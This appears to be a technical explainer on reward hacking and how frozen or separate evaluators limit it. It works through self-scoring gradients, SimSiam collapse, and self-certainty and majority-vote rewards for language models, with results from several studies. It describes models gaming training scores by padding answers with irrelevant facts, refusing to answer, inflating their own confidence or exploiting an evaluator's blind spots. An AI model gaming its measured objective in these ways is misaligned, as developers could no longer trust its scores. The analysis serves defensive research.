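# Frozen teachers and separate evaluators as a defence against models gaming their own training objective

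## Background: teachers, students and measured objectives

A frozen teacher is a machine-learning model whose weights (the adjustable numbers that determine what a model computes) stay fixed while it supplies scores, labels or target probabilities for training another model, the student. Developers use frozen teachers partly as a defence against gaming, also known as reward hacking, in which the training score improves but the behaviour it is meant to measure does not. For example, if one model both writes and scores the answers, training can raise the score by changing how the model scores rather than by improving the answers. Training can't change a frozen teacher's scoring in this way, though the student may still find answers that the teacher scores too highly.

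The idea is older than today's language models. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) described a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no messes and could collect it by closing its eyes. One remedy they suggested for cases where an agent can influence its own reward function was "reward pretraining", which means fitting a reward function in advance from labelled examples, without interacting with the environment, and then leaving it fixed. They noted that a fixed reward function cannot learn anything further, which may create weaknesses of its own.

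### The score and the behaviour it stands for

Suppose developers want a language model to make fewer false claims. When a user asks it for a biography, they want the answer to be true, reasonably full and about the right person. No program computes that, but one can compute, at some expense, the share of the answer's claims that a web search supports.

The student's output is y, its true quality is q(y), and the score it receives is m_φ(y). Here φ denotes the weights of the evaluator, meaning whatever produces the score, and θ denotes the student's weights. Both q and m also depend on the prompt, which the notation omits. The measured objective is the average of m_φ(y) over the student's outputs. Training raises this average without access to q.

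Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, ran this example with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Their basic reward was F/(T + 1), where T is the number of checkable claims in an answer and F is the number that the search supports. They then tried adding a reward for detail, or a reward for answers that a judge model preferred to the starting model's. The results below are averages over six sets of test questions. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o judged the trained model's answer better than the starting model's.

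| Reward used in training | Claims supported (%) | Supported claims per answer | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| Precision only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |

Rewarding precision alone clearly improved the measured objective, but the judge rated the answers worse. When the reward for detail raised both factual measures further, the judge rated the answers lower still. The model was padding its answers with true statements that had little to do with the question. When asked who Leon Wildes was in an early run, it replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The relevance reward corrected most of this and lowered precision by less than two points. Chen and colleagues had no human raters check the outcome,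 so the win rate is itself only a proxy for q.

A model can also make few false claims without becoming more truthful, by saying less or declining to answer. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five training methods for factuality. One of them gives +2 for a correct answer, +1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Their runs of that method collapsed into refusals whenever they used the released learning rate or skipped a preparatory stage of fine-tuning. They also retrained a model on Chen and colleagues' reward, with a tenth of the original amount of training, and found that 36% of its biographies contained claims that were supported but irrelevant. Counting all of a model's claims can rule out some of these explanations. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) did this in *Features as Rewards*, where they reported fewer false claims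 from a model of their own. It made 63.4 claims per answer after training, against 63.6 before, so it was not simply saying less.

In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) use "proxy gap" for the difference between true and measured reward, which is q(y) − m_φ(y) in the notation above. They call it reward hacking when training shifts probability towards outputs that raise m and lower q. A wider definition also includes cases where the score rises but quality stays the same. The wider definition is necessary for self-scoring models, because their scores can change even when their answers don't.

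Amodei and colleagues' cleaning robot can game its score in two ways. It can interfere with the measurement by closing its eyes. Or, if its reward depends on how much bleach it uses, it can pour bleach down the drain, in which case the measurement is accurate but bleach use was a poor measure of cleanliness to begin with. Chen and colleagues' irrelevant facts are an example of the second, because training the student did not alter the model that checked the claims, a separate 70-billion-parameter model connected to a search engine.

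### How training changes the student

At each step of gradient training, software computes how much a slight change to each weight would raise or lower the objective. The list of these slopes is the gradient. The software then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that improves the objective, and repeats the process with new examples.

Written text is an obstacle to this, because a language model draws its answer at random, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a score on the finished text has no usable slope through those draws. Policy-gradient methods work around the problem by sampling answers, scoring them and making the better ones more probable. Write π_θ(y) for the probability that the student produces y. The basic rule, called REINFORCE, appears in Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement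 Learning from Human Feedback*, with the roles of θ and φ exchanged:

∇_θ J = E[ (m_φ(y) − b) · ∇_θ log π_θ(y) ]

J is the measured objective, ∇_θ is the gradient with respect to the student's weights, E is the average over sampled outputs, and b is a baseline, often the mean score of several answers to the same prompt. Suppose four answers to one biography question score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The mean is 0.6, so the update pushes the probabilities of the first two up and the last two down, with three times as much weight on the 0.9 answer as on the 0.7 answer. The scores enter the rule as plain numbers, so it contains no derivative of m_φ.

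When a training objective contains a quantity that depends on θ, developers can apply a stop-gradient, an instruction to treat that quantity as a constant when computing the update. This blocks the direct path by which an update could improve the quantity, but its value can still change because the next step recomputes it with the new weights.

The evaluator can be a model that critiques its own outputs, a separately trained model, a set of fixed rules, a reference source such as Wikipedia, or a tool such as a compiler (Wu, 2025, *Sailing by the Stars*). A reward model predicts how people or another grader would rate an output. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one, fitting its scores so that a larger gap between two answers means a person is more likely to prefer the higher-scoring one. A probe is a simple classifier, much smaller than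 a reward model. It estimates some property, such as whether a claim is false, from a model's activations, which are the internal numbers the model produces as it processes text. Prasad and colleagues trained their probe to reproduce the verdicts of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model with web search.

Distillation moves the student's probabilities for each possible next token towards the teacher's, without using an overall score. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, with a September 2026 edition) describes a version with several specialist teachers as a popular way to merge different skills into one final model.

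Distillation and reinforcement learning both need a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and the usual choice is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence:

D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) = E[ log π_θ(y) − log π_ref(y) ]

The average is over the student's outputs, and π_ref is a reference model. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the student gives more probability to outputs that are improbable under the reference. If the reference gives "yes" and "no" equal probability and the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, the divergence is about 0.37. Swapping the two distributions generally gives a different value.

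A common training objective for language models combines the score with this distance. Training looks for the weights θ that maximise

E[ m_φ(y) ] − β · D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

that is, reward minus β times the KL divergence from a fixed reference model, normally a copy of the student as it stood at the start. Lambert describes β as the strength of the constraint: a larger value keeps the student near its starting point, and a smaller one leaves more freedom to pursue reward. The purpose is to restrain over-optimisation, where training against an imperfect score continues past the point at which real quality begins to fall.

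The reference model in this formula is frozen, but it is not the evaluator. The KL term heavily penalises claims that the starting model would never have made, even if they are true, and does not penalise false claims that it would readily have made. The penalty limits how far the student can move towards high-scoring outputs, but it does not correct the scores. Ackermann and colleagues add that it slows training and may not improve results, and that some recent projects have dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards.

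### Where the evaluator's weights come from

Three arrangements matter for gaming, and they differ in how φ relates to θ.

**The evaluator is the student (φ = θ).** The model that writes the biography also rates its truthfulness using its current weights, which makes it a live evaluator. Each update that changes the writing can also change the rating, so a rise in the average score may come from better biographies, more lenient rating, or both, and the score alone does not show which.

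**The evaluator is fixed.** φ keeps its initial value throughout training. The evaluator may be a copy of the student's starting weights, a reward model or an unrelated model. Apart from any randomness in the grading, a given answer to a given prompt receives the same score throughout training, so the average score can rise only if the student's outputs change.

**The evaluator follows the student slowly.** The standard form is a moving-average teacher, which after every step takes the value

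φ ← αφ + (1 − α)θ

with α a little below 1. At α = 0.99, a lasting change in the student's weights needs about 69 steps to pass halfway into the teacher. The evaluator can therefore benefit from what the student learns. It can also take over the student's errors, only later.

### Frozen and separate

People often conflate frozen evaluators with separate ones. An evaluator is frozen if its weights do not change during training. It is separate if its score comes from weights other than the student's current ones, whether those belong to another copy of the student or to a different model. An evaluator can have both properties, either one, or neither.

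The claim checker in Chen and colleagues' experiment is both frozen and separate, while a live evaluator is neither. A reward model that developers keep retraining on the student's latest outputs is separate but not frozen. Ackermann and colleagues mention such retraining as a resource-intensive way to keep a reward accurate while the student changes. Wang and colleagues warn that an evaluator and a student that adapt to each other may settle on shared blind spots.

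The remaining combination, frozen without being separate, arises when a probe with fixed weights takes its input from the student's own activations. Training changes those activations, so the probe's scores can drift. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) measured this effect. The experimenters fitted a probe to a starting model's activations to detect whether a problem's answer was derivable, and at the chosen layer it was 99% accurate. They then applied it unchanged to later versions of the model. In ten training runs that the paper classes as collapsed, problems with no derivable answer received average scores between +2 and +13, where any positive score means "derivable", so the probe's verdicts at the original cutoff were no longer reliable. The probe still mostly ranked derivable problems above underivable ones. Derivable problems averaged +22 to +27, and a randomly chosen derivable problem outscored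 a randomly chosen underivable one in 92 to 99% of cases.

Prasad and colleagues avoided this during training by running their reward probes on the activations of the frozen starting model as it processed the student's text. The student could then affect the score only through what it wrote.

Separation from the student is also a matter of degree. A frozen copy of the starting student has different weights from the student after the first update, but the two share the same earlier training, so the copy is likely to rate as true a false claim that the student rated as true at the start. A model from another developer may not share that error, but it will have others, and a student under enough training pressure can learn to exploit them.

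Freezing determines whether the standard of measurement can change, and separation determines where that standard comes from. Assessing a design means identifying which ways of gaming each property removes, and which remain open to a student that can change only its own answers.

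## How a self-scoring model can lower its score without changing its behaviour

A self-scoring model can change its average score by writing different text or by giving the same text a different score. Differentiating the average score gives a separate term for each effect, and freezing the evaluator removes the second term.

### The two-term gradient

When the student is its own evaluator, the weights θ determine both the probability of each output and the score that output receives. The measured objective is

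J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y) · m_θ(y)

where the sum runs over every possible output y. This is the average score E[m_θ(y)] written out in full. Since θ occurs in both factors, the product rule gives one sum containing the slope of π_θ and another containing the slope of m_θ. The slope of π_θ(y) equals π_θ(y) · ∇_θ log π_θ(y), so both sums become averages over the student's outputs:

∇_θ J = E[ m_θ(y) · ∇_θ log π_θ(y) ] + E[ ∇_θ m_θ(y) ]

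The left-hand average, or writing term, is the REINFORCE rule without its baseline, and it makes high-scoring text more probable. The right-hand average, or scoring term, holds the text fixed and changes the weights to raise that text's score. If the evaluator has frozen weights φ and sees only the text, m_φ(y) does not depend on θ, so the scoring term is zero and the writing term is the whole gradient. If the score is a penalty, such as a rate of false claims, training steps against the gradient, and both terms lower the score.

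In *REAL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) state this formula as a lemma and point out that the standard policy gradient assumes the scoring term is zero. In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) derive it for a single network that both writes a chain of reasoning and scores it. They note that developers usually leave out the scoring term, either because the reward does not depend on the student's weights or because a stop-gradient keeps the dependence out of the gradient.

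The scoring term averages to zero without any such precaution if the live score is the model's own log-probability for the text it has just sampled. The term is then E[∇_θ log π_θ(y)], which is always zero because the probabilities of all outputs must add up to one. *Approximating Auction Equilibria with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a short proof. The same fact explains why subtracting a constant baseline from the scores leaves the average update unchanged. Most self-scores have no such constraint. For example, a model that rates its answers for truthfulness on a scale of ten can raise every rating at once.

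The scoring term is not always harmful, and two language-model projects keep it deliberately. Zhang and colleagues train models to reason about a piece of work and then give it a mark. The reward falls as the squared distance between that mark and the correct one in the data grows. The training is meant to improve scoring, so deleting the term would remove the most direct way of doing that. Viteri and colleagues have the model write its reasoning and then predict the answer from that reasoning, without the question. The reward is the log-probability the model gives to the known correct answer, minus the log-probability that a frozen copy of the original model gives to it using the copy's own reasoning. With both terms weighted equally, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 19.6% to 57.1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

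Some of that gain could have come from the model getting better at reading its own reasoning, rather than from better reasoning. Viteri and colleagues therefore gave Llama's reasoning to other models, including the much older GPT-2, and found that it still helped them predict the answers, which is evidence that the reasoning had improved too. Both projects score the model against a known correct answer, so it can raise its score only by predicting that answer better. The danger arises when the score depends only on the model's own judgement, as when a model estimates how many of its own claims are false and nobody checks the estimate.

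### A toy case

Suppose a share p = 0.40 of a model's claims are false and the model reports this share as s · p. The readout scale s is 1 when the report is accurate. Training lowers the reported figure. Its slope with respect to s is p, or 0.40, and its slope with respect to p is s, or 1. Let the step size be 0.1 for s and 0.005 for p, on the assumption that behaviour is harder to change than the readout. One step gives

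s = 1 − 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.96
p = 0.40 − 0.005 × 1 = 0.395
s · p = 0.379

The reported rate has fallen by 0.021. On its own, the change in the readout would have lowered it by 0.016 and the change in behaviour by 0.005, so about three quarters of the apparent improvement comes from the readout. Repeating the step widens the gap between the reported and real rates. The last column below shows the same training with s frozen at 1, where the two are equal.

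| Steps | Real rate, live readout | Readout scale | Reported rate, live readout | Real and reported rate, frozen readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 1.00 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.395 | 0.96 | 0.379 | 0.395 |
| 10 | 0.359 | 0.62 | 0.222 | 0.350 |
| 20 | 0.336 | 0.27 | 0.092 | 0.300 |
| 28 | 0.329 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.260 |

After 28 steps, the live readout shows almost no false claims, although a third of the claims are still false. The frozen readout shows a much higher rate, 26%, but the model trained with it is more truthful. This is because the slope with respect to p is s, so the pressure on the model to write fewer false claims shrinks with the readout and has nearly gone by the end. A live evaluator can therefore slow real improvement as well as exaggerate it.

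How much of the fall in score comes from the readout rather than behaviour depends on the assumed step sizes. If both step sizes were 0.005, the readout would account for only about a seventh of the first fall. At the starting values, the readout contributes more than behaviour when its step size is more than 6.25 times as large. The ratio is plausibly large in a real model, because a single adjustment can lower every estimate at once, whereas making fewer false claims may require changes across thousands of separate facts. The toy case assumes this difference, so it is not evidence for it.

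### Three routes to a better score

The scoring term is one of three ways a measured score can improve without a matching improvement in behaviour. This can happen only when the update differentiates the score with respect to the student's current weights, as when developers use a model's certainty about its own text directly as a loss. Policy gradient prevents it by treating the scores as fixed numbers. In the toy case, a policy-gradient step would change p, with no gradient through s.

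The readout may change anyway, because the evaluator and the writer share weights. Suppose training changes the weights by a small amount Δθ to improve the writing. The score of a fixed text y then changes by approximately ∇_θ m_θ(y) · Δθ, which is zero only if the update is orthogonal to the gradient of the score. *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same interference in networks that estimate the value of many situations. Because the estimates share weights, an update aimed at one also changes the others, which would not happen in a table with a separate entry for each situation.

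Drift of this kind can make the reported rate too high as well as too low. Suppose ten steps of training bring the real false-claim rate down to 0.35. If the readout scale drifts to 0.90 during those steps, the reported rate is 0.315, which overstates the progress. If it drifts to 1.10, the reported rate is 0.385, which hides most of the progress. When a policy-gradient update subtracts the mean score of several answers to the same prompt, a uniform shift in all the scores cancels out and distorts only the figure that developers see. An uneven shift also changes which answers training rewards. If the model becomes more lenient towards confident answers in particular, the next update will make confident answers more common, whether or not they are true.

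Freezing also prevents this, as long as it covers every step from the text to the score, which it did not for the probe in *Honesty Is a Race*.

Even a fully frozen evaluator makes mistakes, and a student can improve its score by producing outputs that the evaluator overrates. Write Δ(y) for the proxy gap q(y) − m_φ(y), which is negative when the evaluator scores an output too highly. Substituting q − Δ for the score splits the writing term:

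E[ m_φ(y) · ∇_θ log π_θ(y) ] = E[ q(y) · ∇_θ log π_θ(y) ] − E[ Δ(y) · ∇_θ log π_θ(y) ]

The part containing q rewards real quality, but the part containing Δ moves probability towards whatever the evaluator overrates, and freezing φ does not remove it. If a frozen claim checker passes any false statement that includes an exact date, the student can halve its measured rate of false claims by adding exact dates to half of them, while p stays at 0.40. Wang and colleagues attribute such errors to compression. An evaluator reduces many features of an answer to one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may receive the same score, and training then does not favour the valid proof if the fabricated one is easier to produce.

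*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) offers a way to judge how good a fixed evaluator would have to be to rule this out. It calls a measured reward and a true reward hackable if some change of policy, or how the system behaves, raises one and lowers the other. In its example, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point. A measure that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A measure that counts the attic and the bedroom is not hackable as long as the robot follows a fixed plan, because no fixed plan scores higher than another on that measure but lower on the true reward.

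That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic nine times in ten, earns an average of 1.9 true points but only 0.9 measured ones. A robot that cleans only the attic earns 1 of each, so the worse robot gets the higher measured score. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, over the set of all randomised policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them is constant. The result is relevant to language models because they choose their words at random. It is also deliberately strict. It shows that some harmful change exists, but not that training will find it, and they leave open when a hackable measure might be safe under limited optimisation.

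| Training design | Gradient through the measurement | Drift through shared weights | Outputs that exploit the evaluator's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live evaluator, differentiated score | Open | Open | Open |
| Live evaluator, policy gradient | Closed | Open | Open |
| Frozen evaluator that reads only the text | Closed | Closed | Open |

### Representation collapse in self-supervised vision

In computer vision, a model can reach a perfect score by changing the standard it is scored against. Self-supervised learning trains a network on images without labels. One approach takes two altered versions, or views, of the same photograph, such as two crops with different colours, and trains the network to give them similar representations, which are lists of numbers describing an image. This is meant to teach the network what the views have in common, such as the object they show. But the network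 can also satisfy the objective by giving every image the same representation, a failure called representation collapse. The two views then agree perfectly, and the representation contains no information about the image.

Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, isolated one condition that prevents it. Their method, SimSiam, passes both views through the same encoder f, giving z₁ and z₂. A small additional network h, the predictor, transforms one of the results and tries to match the other. The loss is

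L = −½ · cos( h(z₁), sg(z₂) ) − ½ · cos( h(z₂), sg(z₁) )

where cos measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction and sg is a stop-gradient. The lowest possible loss is −1. In each half of the loss, the branch inside the stop-gradient supplies the target. Without the stop-gradient, an update can move the prediction towards the target or the target towards the prediction, which corresponds to the writing and scoring terms above.

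Chen and He trained the network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, with and without the stop-gradient, keeping everything else the same. They then fitted a simple classifier to the network's representations to test what it had learned. With the stop-gradient, the classifier reached 67.7% accuracy. Without it, the loss was lower, falling quickly to its minimum of −1, but the representations stopped varying from image to image and the classifier's accuracy was 0.1%, no better than guessing.

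The stop-gradient was not enough by itself. When Chen and He kept it but removed the predictor h, accuracy was again 0.1%. This is because, without h, one half of the loss pulls z₁ towards z₂ and the other half pulls z₂ towards z₁. Each stop-gradient blocks a pull that the other half still supplies, so the update has the same direction as with no stop-gradient, but half the size. SimSiam's target still changes during training, since the stop-gradient does not freeze the network that produces it.

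SimSiam also works when its targets stay fixed for a while. In other runs in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, with a slightly different learning-rate schedule, Chen and He computed the targets in advance and reused them while the encoder trained. Accuracy was 68.1% when the targets were updated at every step, 68.9% when they were updated every 100 steps, and 67.0% when they were updated once per pass through the data. Chen and He suggested that SimSiam in effect alternates between fitting the encoder to a set of target representations and updating those targets. They acknowledged that this describes what the method might be optimising but does not explain why it avoids collapse.

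*Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs* (Tian, Chen and Ganguli, 2021) later explained part of this by analysing a version in which the encoder and predictor are both linear, meaning each only multiplies its input by a matrix. It proved that without the stop-gradient, the encoder's weights shrink to zero under a mild condition, so every image receives the same representation. The same happens without the predictor.

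Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?*, rejected part of Chen and He's account. Chen and He had proposed that the predictor approximates an average over many views of an image. Zhang and colleagues computed that average directly from 10 or 25 views, but training without a predictor still collapsed. When they moved the stop-gradient to the predictor's input, so that the encoder could learn only by bringing the target closer to the prediction, accuracy fell from 66.6% to 1%. They proposed instead that, with the stop-gradient in its usual place, the predictor adds a component to the gradient that counteracts the average of all the representations and reduces the overlap between their dimensions. *Self-Supervised Representation Learning as Mutual Information Maximization* (2025) also found that alternating updates did not prevent collapse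 on their own, but adding a trainable predictor did.

When part of a gradient is deleted, the remaining update may no longer improve the stated objective. *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Ponce, Terver and colleagues, 2025) proves that the update in SimSiam-style training is not, in general, the gradient of any smooth function, so no loss curve can be relied on to measure its progress. The same holds for related methods that take their targets from a moving-average teacher. The paper also proves that if either kind of training converges, it generally converges to something other than the collapsed solution. When video models were trained with both methods, neither appeared to converge, although accuracy improved for a time. In small simulations with one-dimensional inputs, training usually converged but sometimes reached a trivial solution. These results support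 the stop-gradient as a practical remedy but do not guarantee that it works.

Another remedy is to change the objective so that a constant output no longer scores well. *LeJEPA* (2025) adds a loss called SIGReg, which penalises representations that are not evenly spread out. With this loss, the experimenters could remove both the predictor and the separate teacher without collapse, though keeping a teacher gave a small improvement for one family of networks.

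A fixed target removes the problem more simply. *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) compared ordinary image classification, where each category has a fixed label, with a version where the network also learns a representation for each label. Fixed labels cannot collapse into one another, because changing the network's weights does not move them. With learnable labels, accuracy on the training images of two standard datasets rose quickly and then declined, while the loss continued to fall. The loss fell because the labels were moving towards one another, which made them easier to match, but this also made the categories harder to tell apart.

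In their mathematical model, the decline comes from examples that the network cannot classify consistently, for instance because some labels are wrong. If every example fits its category, the labels can stay apart, but a small share of misfits slowly pulls them together, so the damage appears only after the early gains. When Yao and colleagues added a stop-gradient and a shared projection layer, accuracy on handwritten digits stayed high, and the loss levelled off well above the very low values it had reached during collapse. They caution that rare collapses can still occur, especially in long runs, because the training updates are partly random.

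## Language models rewarded for their own confidence or agreement

A developer who has mathematics problems but no answers to them can still use them to train a language model by reinforcement learning. The developer can reward the model for being confident in its solutions or for reaching the same answer repeatedly. Both methods rely on the observation that models are more often right when they are confident or consistent. Both also compute the score from the model's current weights, so the evaluator changes as the model trains.

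### Two rewards that need no answer key

Self-certainty measures how far a model's next-token probabilities are from uniform. For an answer y with n tokens, it is

SC(y) = (1/n) · Σ_t D_KL( U ‖ π_θ(· | y_<t) )

where y_<t is the text before token t, and U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. The score is zero if the model finds every next token equally likely, and it has no upper limit. With a vocabulary of four tokens, the probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 score about 0.43, while 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 score about 2.08. Nothing in the formula refers to whether the answer is correct.

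A majority-vote reward scores each of a model's answers to a problem by whether it matches the most common answer. Suppose a model produces seven solutions with the final answers 12, 12, 12, 15, 15, 9 and 8. The most common answer, 12, becomes the pseudo-label, which is the answer treated as correct during training. The three solutions ending in 12 receive a reward of 1 and the others receive 0. Despite the name, the winning answer does not need more than half the votes. TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning), a 2025 method, uses this reward.

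Under policy gradient, either score can still drift, because each update changes the student's confidence and its votes.

### Intuitor

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced Intuitor, a method whose only reward is self-certainty. They trained small models from Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 family on the 7,500 problems in the MATH training set, without using the answers. The model wrote seven solutions to each problem. GRPO, a policy-gradient method, then subtracted the mean of the seven scores from each score and divided by their standard deviation. For comparison, they also ran GRPO with a reward for correct answers and, separately, with a reward for the most common answer. The table below shows the results for the 3-billion-parameter model, in per cent. GSM8K and MATH500 test mathematics, and the other two benchmarks test writing code and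 predicting its output.

| Reward used in training | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Correct answer | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Rewarding a model for self-certainty produced most of the improvement in mathematics that rewarding it for correct answers did, and a larger improvement on code. The model rewarded for self-certainty may have done better on code partly because it followed instructions better. In examples that Zhao and colleagues print, the model rewarded for correct answers returned an empty code template for one problem and refused another.

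The 1.5-billion-parameter model's improvement from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K calls for similar caution. The starting model produced repetitive nonsense when given a chat-style prompt, so learning to respond to the prompt at all probably accounts for much of the gain. But not every update would have helped, since the 3-billion-parameter model's performance fell severely when Zhao and colleagues gave it random rewards.

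The method's results also depended on the starting model and the settings. With the original settings, training larger models collapsed at the start. After Zhao and colleagues simplified the prompt, reduced the learning rate and sampled more solutions, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 75.0% on MATH500, the same as when it was trained with correct answers. A Llama base model that started with near-zero accuracy did not improve.

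### Confidence used directly as a loss

Zhao and colleagues also removed the policy gradient and minimised negative self-certainty as an ordinary loss. On text the model has already sampled, the gradient of such a loss contains only the scoring term, so the update makes the model more certain about that text without favouring the better of two solutions. Self-certainty rose rapidly. Accuracy also rose at first, which suggests that confidence carried some useful information, but then the model collapsed. The policy-gradient version trained stably and ended with higher accuracy.

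A model can raise its self-certainty everywhere by scaling up the raw scores it converts into next-token probabilities. Doubling them in the four-token example changes 0.7 and 0.1 to about 0.94 and 0.02, and raises self-certainty from 0.43 to 1.59. The most probable token stays the same, so a model that always picks that token would write the same text as before. The experiment does not establish that training took this route, but doing so would lower the loss. GRPO gives no credit for an equal rise across all seven solutions.

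This comparison is the closest language-model counterpart to removing the stop-gradient from SimSiam. It supports blocking the gradient through the score, but it does not show that a frozen scorer would work even better. In a separate test by Zhao and colleagues, the student learned to exploit a frozen scorer.

### How rewarding the majority sharpens a model

Even without a gradient through the score, rewarding a model's favourite answer makes that answer more probable. The usual objective, reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model, shows by how much. For any fixed reward r, define

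π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and substituting for π_ref in the objective gives

E[ r(y) ] − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · log Z − β · D_KL(π ‖ π*)

Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π*, which is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted by exp(r/β).

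Suppose a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.6 and the right one with probability 0.4. The vote is large enough for the wrong answer to win, so it earns a reward of 1 and the right answer earns 0. With β = 0.5, the wrong answer's weight is multiplied by e², or about 7.39:

right answer = 0.4 / (0.6 × 7.39 + 0.4) ≈ 0.083

If this result becomes the next reference model, the same calculation lowers the right answer's probability to about 0.012. Had that probability started at 0.6, it would have risen to 0.917 and then 0.988. The reward amplifies whichever answer is ahead. *Co-RL* (2026) proves that, with one correct and one incorrect answer, an even split is unstable because any lead tends to grow.

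Keeping the original reference would stop the decline at 0.083 in this example, but this protection requires a large β. At β = 0.005, a value Zhao and colleagues used, the multiplier is e²⁰⁰, so the penalty hardly limits the favourite's final probability.

Real training moves only part of the way towards π* at each step. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) prove that the favourite's probability still approaches 1 if the favourite never changes and every update makes at least some minimum progress. They tested this by training on four problems, one at a time, with 1,024 sampled answers per step. Over 50 steps, the favourite's share rose from 7–15% to 98.5–99.8%. Training on one problem at a time leaves out the influence of other problems, which also matters.

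Freezing the votes would not help in the worked example, because the wrong answer would keep its reward. In another test, He and colleagues computed majority-vote rewards once, for 1,024 problems, and then used them for 1,024 updates. The model's answers came to agree completely, and its accuracy on three mathematics competitions fell to zero. The run also reused text from the starting model throughout, which can destabilise training by itself, so the frozen votes may not be the only cause.

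### Early gains, later collapse

He et al. then followed such rewards over long training runs. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on three competitions. Early on, majority-vote training matched or beat training with correct answers. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising, but its agreement with the true reward and the model's test accuracy both fell.

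*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable rewards, reports two majority-vote runs with this pattern. In one, agreement with the true reward fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps. In the other, the accuracy of the sampled answers fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the training reward rose.

He and colleagues compared five rewards, tuning the settings for each one separately:

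| Reward | What raises it | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Agreement on the final answer | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from uniform | Gradual decline |
| Probability of the whole answer | Fewer and more predictable tokens | Very short answers |
| Average log-probability per token | Predictable tokens | Repetition |
| Low average entropy (uncertainty) per token | Little uncertainty about each next token | Repetition |

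The last three failures follow from the formulas. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so length lowers it. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.35, and a hundred give less than 0.00003. Averaging over tokens removes the penalty for length, but a model can then raise its average by adding text that is easy to predict, such as a phrase it has already written. Zhao and colleagues saw the same tendencies. When they rewarded their smaller model for low entropy, it ended up printing a single character regardless of the prompt.

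Self-certainty rewards do not always lead to a gradual decline. In *Two is better than one* (2026), a model rewarded only for self-certainty ended up producing only templates of about 100 tokens.

He et al. varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of answers (votes) per problem. Nearly all settings eventually led to a decline, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.005 delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. Training collapsed within 180 steps with 32 votes per problem and within 220 with 16, but lasted a full pass with eight or fewer. More votes identify the model's most common answer more reliably, even when that answer is wrong.

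These time scales limit what Intuitor's results can show. Its main runs lasted 58 steps, and runs on the larger models lasted 117. The studies used different models, data and batch sizes, so their step counts are not directly comparable, but 58 steps may have been too few for a collapse to appear. *Checking the Checkers* notes that self-certainty collapsed in longer runs elsewhere.

The starting model also affects the timing. In majority-vote training, Qwen2.5-1.5B's agreement with the true reward was near zero by step 200. Agreement stayed above 0.8 throughout for a related model that had already been trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a larger model. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found a similar benefit for a small Llama model. Fine-tuning it on written-out reasoning before reinforcement learning let it improve under self-generated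 rewards, but fine-tuning it only on final solutions did not.

He and colleagues propose using the number of training steps before a model collapses as a low-compute test of whether it is worth training with correct answers. Across seven models, those that collapsed later gained more from such training. The test does require an answer key, although He and colleagues describe it as needing none, because they define collapse as the step at which agreement with the true reward falls below 1%, and computing that agreement requires the answers.

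### Where collapse did not occur

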